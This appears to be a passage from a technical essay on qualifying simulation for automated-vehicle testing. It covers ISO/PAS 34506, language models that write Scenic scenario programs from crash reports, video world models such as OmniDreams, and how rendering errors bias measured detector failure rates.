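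ISO/PAS 34506:2026, whose publication Highways News reported in November 2026, is the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. It covers how well the simulation environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. A manufacturer can use the results to support an application for approval under Regulation No. 185, but it still has to meet the regulation's own requirements.

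Given the track results, it makes sense to assess how a simulator is used as well as how it performs. The simulator that Fremont and colleagues used was good enough to select dangerous tests but not to guarantee that the real car would pass. A rating of the simulator alone would not show that difference.

Highways News describes the standard and the two regulations as applying to the whole test environment, and mentions no separate requirement for perception or rendered images. "Fit for purpose" could still cover perception, because a manufacturer that submits rendered images as evidence about its detector is using them for that purpose. The most relevant evidence that the images are fit for that purpose would be a set of matched real and generated scenes, with a count of the dangerous mistakes the detector makes in only one scene of a pair.

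Siddartha Khastgir, who co-wrote the three papers on decisive features, led the work on the standard with Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada. Wayve, a company that develops automated driving, contributed to the standard. Daniel Quirke of Wayve welcomed it but said he hoped it would develop further "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods".

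## Can learned models replace the game engine and the hand-written program?

Engineers usually write a scene generator's scenario program by hand, and artists model the streets and cars that the game engine draws. A language model can now write the program from a crash report or a one-line description, and a video model can produce the images.

If a language model replaces the hand-written program and writes the wrong one, testers examine the wrong scenes, but the labels are still correct because the game engine draws whatever the program specifies. A video model that replaces the game engine may draw an image that doesn't match the program, and then the labels are wrong.

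### Programs from crash reports

Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues (2024), in *ScenicNL*, turned Californian crash reports on automated vehicles into Scenic programs. Their system works in five steps:

1. A language model plays three crash-reconstruction experts who discuss which objects in the report matter.
2. The model lists what the report leaves out, such as speeds or the weather.
3. The "experts" settle each open question with a value or, where they are unsure, a probability distribution.
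4. The model writes the program in parts, and the Scenic compiler checks each one. If a part fails, the system sends the error message back to the model for another attempt.
5. The system joins the parts and runs the program in CARLA, again sending back any errors.

About 90% of the resulting programs were valid Scenic, compared with 1% when the team just asked a model for a program and 11% when they added a few examples. People who knew Scenic gave the programs 4.1 out of 5 for how well they matched the reports, but only for the easy reports. A crash between an automated vehicle and a cyclist already counted as medium difficulty, and the system couldn't reproduce most of the medium cases because CARLA had no suitable map.

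In one of those crashes, the report didn't describe how the cyclist was riding, so the model guessed `BIKE_SPEED = Normal(10, 1)`. Scenic measures speed in metres per second, so the average is 36 km/h, which is very fast for a cyclist in a city. The guess is poor, but anyone who reads the program can find it and change it.

### Compiling, running and matching

Checking that generated code is valid is a weak test. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) points out that a file containing only comments would pass. It cites a fine-tuned model whose programs compiled 99.9% of the time but produced a valid simulation only 58.7% of the time.

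A program that runs can still simulate the wrong events. Bauerfeind and colleagues asked 11 researchers to rate simulations of 30 descriptions. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 52.8 out of 100, while the reference programs scored 93.8. Together, the five models earned 67% of the available points on easy descriptions but only 24% on hard ones. This is partly because language models are trained on very little Scenic code. The team's collection of 146 programs with descriptions is one of the largest publicly available.

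*ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) assembles scenes from a database of short Scenic snippets instead of asking a language model for new code during a test. GPT-4 wrote many of the snippets, and people corrected them. A language model splits each new description into the other road user's behaviour, the road layout and the starting positions. For each part, the system retrieves the snippet with the most similar description, then joins the snippets. This makes syntax errors less likely, but the database limits what the system can express. The search always returns a snippet, even when none fits, so a request for a mattress on the road could produce a parked car.

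Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, combine the two approaches. Their system retrieves snippets only as examples, and the language model writes new code one component at a time, with the earlier components in view. They tested it on 123 descriptions from UN vehicle regulations, American crash data and a CARLA driving benchmark, and reran two earlier systems with the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash:

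| System | Programs that ran | Match with description, if the program ran | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76.4% | 76.1% | 58.2% |
| ChatScene | 30.1% | 36.7% | 11.0% |
| NL2Scenic (Bauerfeind and colleagues) | 16.3% | 66.8% | 10.9% |

The combined score is the product of the other two columns, so a program that doesn't run scores zero. Chat2Scenic's programs matched the description on 96% of weather and lighting and 91% of road layout, but only 58% of the road users and their actions, which matter most for a near miss.

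None of the programs ran when the model was given neither examples nor instructions about Scenic. Instructions about syntax raised the share that ran to 12%, a fixed set of examples raised it to 47%, and adding retrieved snippets and step-by-step reasoning raised it to 76%. Also adding passages from Scenic's documentation lowered it to 57%. Stronger language models than Gemini 3 Flash now exist and may do better, although the larger Gemini 3 Pro did worse in this test, at 60%.

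#### Filling in a form instead

Another option is to let the language model fill in a form and leave the code to a template. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) does this with American crash reports that include a sketch. GPT-4o mini chose values for fields such as the weather, the type of road and each vehicle's behaviour, and ordinary software inserted them into a Scenic template. In 50 cases, the weather and road fields always matched those a person had filled in, and the vehicle fields matched 97% of the time.

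These figures are much higher than Chat2Scenic's, but they measure an easier task. The form reduces each crash to a few categories, and the template supports four road shapes. The software also fills gaps in the form with fixed defaults. An unspecified speed becomes 10 metres per second, which the template can vary between 8 and 12. If the other car's direction is missing, the software assumes the car is oncoming, which Safa and colleagues call the "highest risk configuration". A rear-end crash with an incomplete form could therefore become a head-on crash, and the program would run without an error.

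*PlannerForge* (2026) divides the work similarly, using the language model to interpret the request and conventional tools to produce the map and the vehicles' paths. This rules out impossible roads. The paper lists a misread location among the errors that its format check catches, but such a check can only reject a place that doesn't exist. It would accept Munich even if the user had asked for Boston.

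### What the program still contributes

Even when a language model can describe a scene directly to a simulator or a video model, it is useful to have a program in between, mainly because the program records what was tested. Suppose an engineer asks a language model for 1,000 scenes with a badly parked car, and the detector fails in 30 of them. If the model invented each scene separately, nobody knows what distribution the 3% failure rate applies to. Had it written the five-line Scenic program, which makes the car's angle uniform between 10 and 20 degrees on either side, another team could draw 1,000 new scenes from the same distribution.

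Mistakes in a program are also easy to correct. Chang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the near-accident programs for their benchmark from collision reports. Each program took about 30 seconds to generate and typically needed only minor changes by a person. *AutonomyLens* (2026), which covers drones and other autonomous systems, recommends treating a language model's output as a proposal and keeping scenarios as reviewed files with a version history.

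Reading the program isn't always enough, because a behaviour can look right in code and go wrong in the simulator. *AURORA* (2026) notes that a scenario can run successfully without satisfying the request. Its system for drones and cars therefore splits the request into separate requirements, measures each one during the run, and repairs the part of the scenario that failed. Temporal logic suits these checks. If the crash report has a van entering the junction before the cyclist, a one-line formula can reject every run in which the cyclist enters first. A person should check that formula, because a language model that misread the report could write the same mistake into both the program and the test.

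### Two kinds of learned renderer

Reconstruction starts from a recorded drive. Software fits a 3D model, often made of Gaussian splats, to the camera images and then draws the scene from new positions. A tester can move the vehicle half a metre to the left or make the car ahead brake earlier. The result looks like the real street because the model is built from images of it.

The recordings also limit what reconstruction can show. If the recording vehicle passed a parked car on one side, its cameras did not record the other side, and turning the parked car by 20 degrees in the reconstruction may expose surfaces that the software has to fill in. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), reconstruction works poorly beyond the recorded route, with new objects, and under very different conditions, such as a change of weather.

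A world model generates the images instead. It is a neural network trained on a large amount of video to predict the next frames from the previous ones and some instructions. In GAIA-1, an early driving world model from 2023, one network converts video, text and driving actions into a sequence of symbols and predicts the symbols that follow. A second network turns the predicted symbols into video.

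OmniDreams connects such a model to a simulator in closed loop. NVIDIA trained it on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. Each step works as follows:

1. The driving system chooses an action.
2. The simulator updates the positions of the vehicle and everything around it.
3. It draws a simple diagram of what the camera should see, with coloured lines for lanes and 3D boxes for road users.
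4. The video model turns the diagram, a text prompt and its earlier frames into eight new photorealistic frames.
5. The driving system receives those frames and chooses its next action.

The single-camera version produces 68 frames per second on one data-centre GPU, which is fast enough for real-time tests. *HelloWorld* (2026) presents a similar model that also works from maps and 3D boxes, and generates seven camera views and lidar data.

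The diagram in step 3 serves as the scene parameters, which a Scenic program could in principle supply. But it contains much less than a game engine's scene. NVIDIA's boxes give a road user's position, size and heading but not its colour, so a tester who wanted an orange car behind traffic cones would have to request the colour in the text prompt. The cones are harder to specify because they aren't among the things NVIDIA lists, which are boxes for vehicles, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and fixed features such as poles and signs from a city map.

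### When the image doesn't match the label

A game engine draws each car at the position given in the scene parameters. A video model has learned to draw cars where the boxes are, but it will sometimes leave one out, draw it in the wrong place or add one that has no box.

Let *e* be the share of scenes in which the image disobeys the labels. The checker's verdict can be wrong only in those scenes, so

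$$\left|\,p_{\text{measured}}-p_{\text{true}}\,\right|\le e$$

where *p* is the failure rate on the generated scenes. Suppose a detector fails in 30 of 1,000 scenes, or 3%, and *e* is 2%. The video model then disobeyed in 20 scenes. At one extreme, it left out the requested car in all 20, and the detector correctly reported nothing but the checker recorded a miss. Only 10 failures are real, so the true rate is 1%. At the other extreme, the model added an unrequested car in 20 scenes that passed, and the detector missed every one. There are then 50 real failures, and the true rate is 5%.

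Sampling error adds to this. With 30 failures in 1,000 independent scenes, the measured failure rate has a 95% interval of about 2% to 4%, so the combined range is from almost zero to about 6%.

The effect on counterexamples is worse. In the first case, 20 of the 30 apparent failures are renderer errors, even though the renderer followed the scene description in 98% of all scenes. A search that uses feedback could raise that proportion further. If the video model tends to leave out dark cars at dusk, those scenes will have low robustness values, and a cross-entropy search will generate more of them. Engineers who retrained the detector on the resulting images would teach it to report cars that aren't there. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) makes the same point about driving policies, calling a realistic video that doesn't follow the steering command "worse than useless for policy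 learning".

In closed-loop simulation, a missing car is also a collision hazard that the driving system cannot see. The simulator still has the car in its list of objects, so it can record a crash where the road looks empty.

#### Checking one network with another

One way to measure *e* is to run a second detector on the generated images and discard any scene in which it can't find the requested objects, but it may miss the same cars as the detector under test. Suppose the video model renders every requested object correctly and the tested detector has a true failure rate of 3%. If the second detector also misses the car in half of those failures, the filter discards those scenes as rendering errors, and the measured failure rate drops to about 1.5%. The discarded scenes are likely to be the hardest ones, such as a faint car in fog.

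A checker that is much better than the tested detector reduces this problem. Unlike the detector, it doesn't have to run in real time, and it can use later frames to find a car in an earlier one. But its errors can still be related to the renderer's. NVIDIA obtained the 3D boxes for OmniDreams' training videos by automatic detection and tracking. If that software often missed dark cars at night, the training set would contain dark cars without boxes, and the video model could learn to add such cars to night scenes unprompted. NVIDIA discards clips with highly uncertain labels, but this doesn't remove errors that the software makes with high confidence. A checker built on the same software would then miss the added cars.

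#### How often do video models disobey?

Published scores don't translate easily into *e*. Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, generated driving scenes with five video models and had a learned judge score them from 1 to 4:

| Video model | Match with text prompt | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|
| Panacea | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Vista | 3.1 | 1.9 |
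| MagicDriveDiT | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Open-Sora Plan | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Cosmos | 3.1 | 1.9 |

A score of 3.1 for following a text prompt doesn't measure how many cars were in the wrong place. The models' scores are also so similar that the judge may be missing differences between them. Baraldi and colleagues consider human annotation more reliable. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be considerably better.

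The low scores for consistency over time matter even for perception requirements that need no labels, such as "no object may vanish between frames". A good detector will violate this requirement if a car vanishes in the video itself. In one example from Baraldi and colleagues, a blue car suddenly appears from behind a truck. In another, traffic lights float in the air.

The ACT-Bench test uses a separate network to estimate the vehicle's path from the generated video, then compares that path with the driving command. This checks whether the camera moved as instructed, but it doesn't check the positions of other cars. The estimator is also a learned model, so its errors affect the result.

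#### Inspection and fixed geometry

The most direct remedy is for people to inspect a random sample of the images. If they inspect 300 and find no disobedience, *e* is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That is enough to interpret a measured failure rate of 10%, but not one of 0.5%. If a detector passes 4,000 random scenes, its failure rate is below 0.075%, ignoring disobedience. To get an equally low limit on *e*, people would have to inspect about 4,000 images without finding an error. At ten seconds per image this takes 11 hours, which is feasible for a final test but not for every round of a search. During a search, it makes more sense to inspect only the counterexamples, because there are fewer of them and disobedience does the most damage there.

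Engineers can also restrict what the video model can change. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) combines a reconstruction module with a generative one. The reconstruction module supplies fixed geometry, which limits how far the generated video drifts, and the generative module fills in areas that no camera recorded. The fixed geometry should make labels more reliable for the reconstructed parts of the scene. The generated parts, including any rare object that wasn't in the recording, still need checking.

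### Rare events and Waymo's recalls

World models are attractive mainly because they can show events that a fleet has seldom or never recorded. Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model in February with simulations of events such as a vehicle driving the wrong way toward the Waymo car. That simulation first follows a real event, then switches to generated camera and lidar data. Engineers can change a simulation through text prompts, driving inputs or the layout of the scene. When the model was introduced, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, so an event that happens once in 100 million miles would have appeared only about twice in the recordings.

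The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), can generate floods, tornadoes and animals crossing the road. This general training is the best reason to think the model can go beyond Waymo's own data, since many people have filmed floods. A Waymo spokeswoman, quoted by TTNews, said the model lets the company explore situations its fleet had never directly observed.

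Learned models may not be able to replace the game engine and the hand-written program. A survey of generative AI for driving tests by Song and colleagues lists weak performance on underrepresented data among the common problems, and rare events are underrepresented by definition. NVIDIA tries to compensate by giving clips of construction zones and unusual weather more weight in training. Video of a flood also doesn't show how a particular lidar responds to standing water, so Waymo had to train its model further to produce lidar data for its own sensors.

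Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned two situations of this kind, closed construction zones and flooded roads. The recalls are evidence that problems reached vehicles in service, but they do not by themselves show that the World Model failed, because the affected software may have been in use before anyone tested it with the model. Even if Waymo had simulated both situations beforehand, it could have missed the problems. For example, the generated water might have looked unlike real floodwater to the sensors, or the scenes might have been too few or too similar.

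The requirement could also have been inadequate. A car that drives slowly into a closed lane or a flooded underpass may never come within 5 metres of another road user, so it would satisfy the distance requirement used in many of the falsification experiments. A tester would need a separate rule, such as "never enter a closed lane" or "never enter water deeper than 20 centimetres", and the simulator would need data on where the closure or deep water is.

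A video model prompted for "a flooded road" draws a wet surface without specifying the water's depth, so the same picture could show a puddle or a metre of water. A prompt for the construction zone might produce a convincing row of cones, but the checker would have no coordinates for them and couldn't determine whether the car had driven past the closure. In a game engine, someone has to model the cones and set the water level by hand, and the checker can use those values as ground truth.
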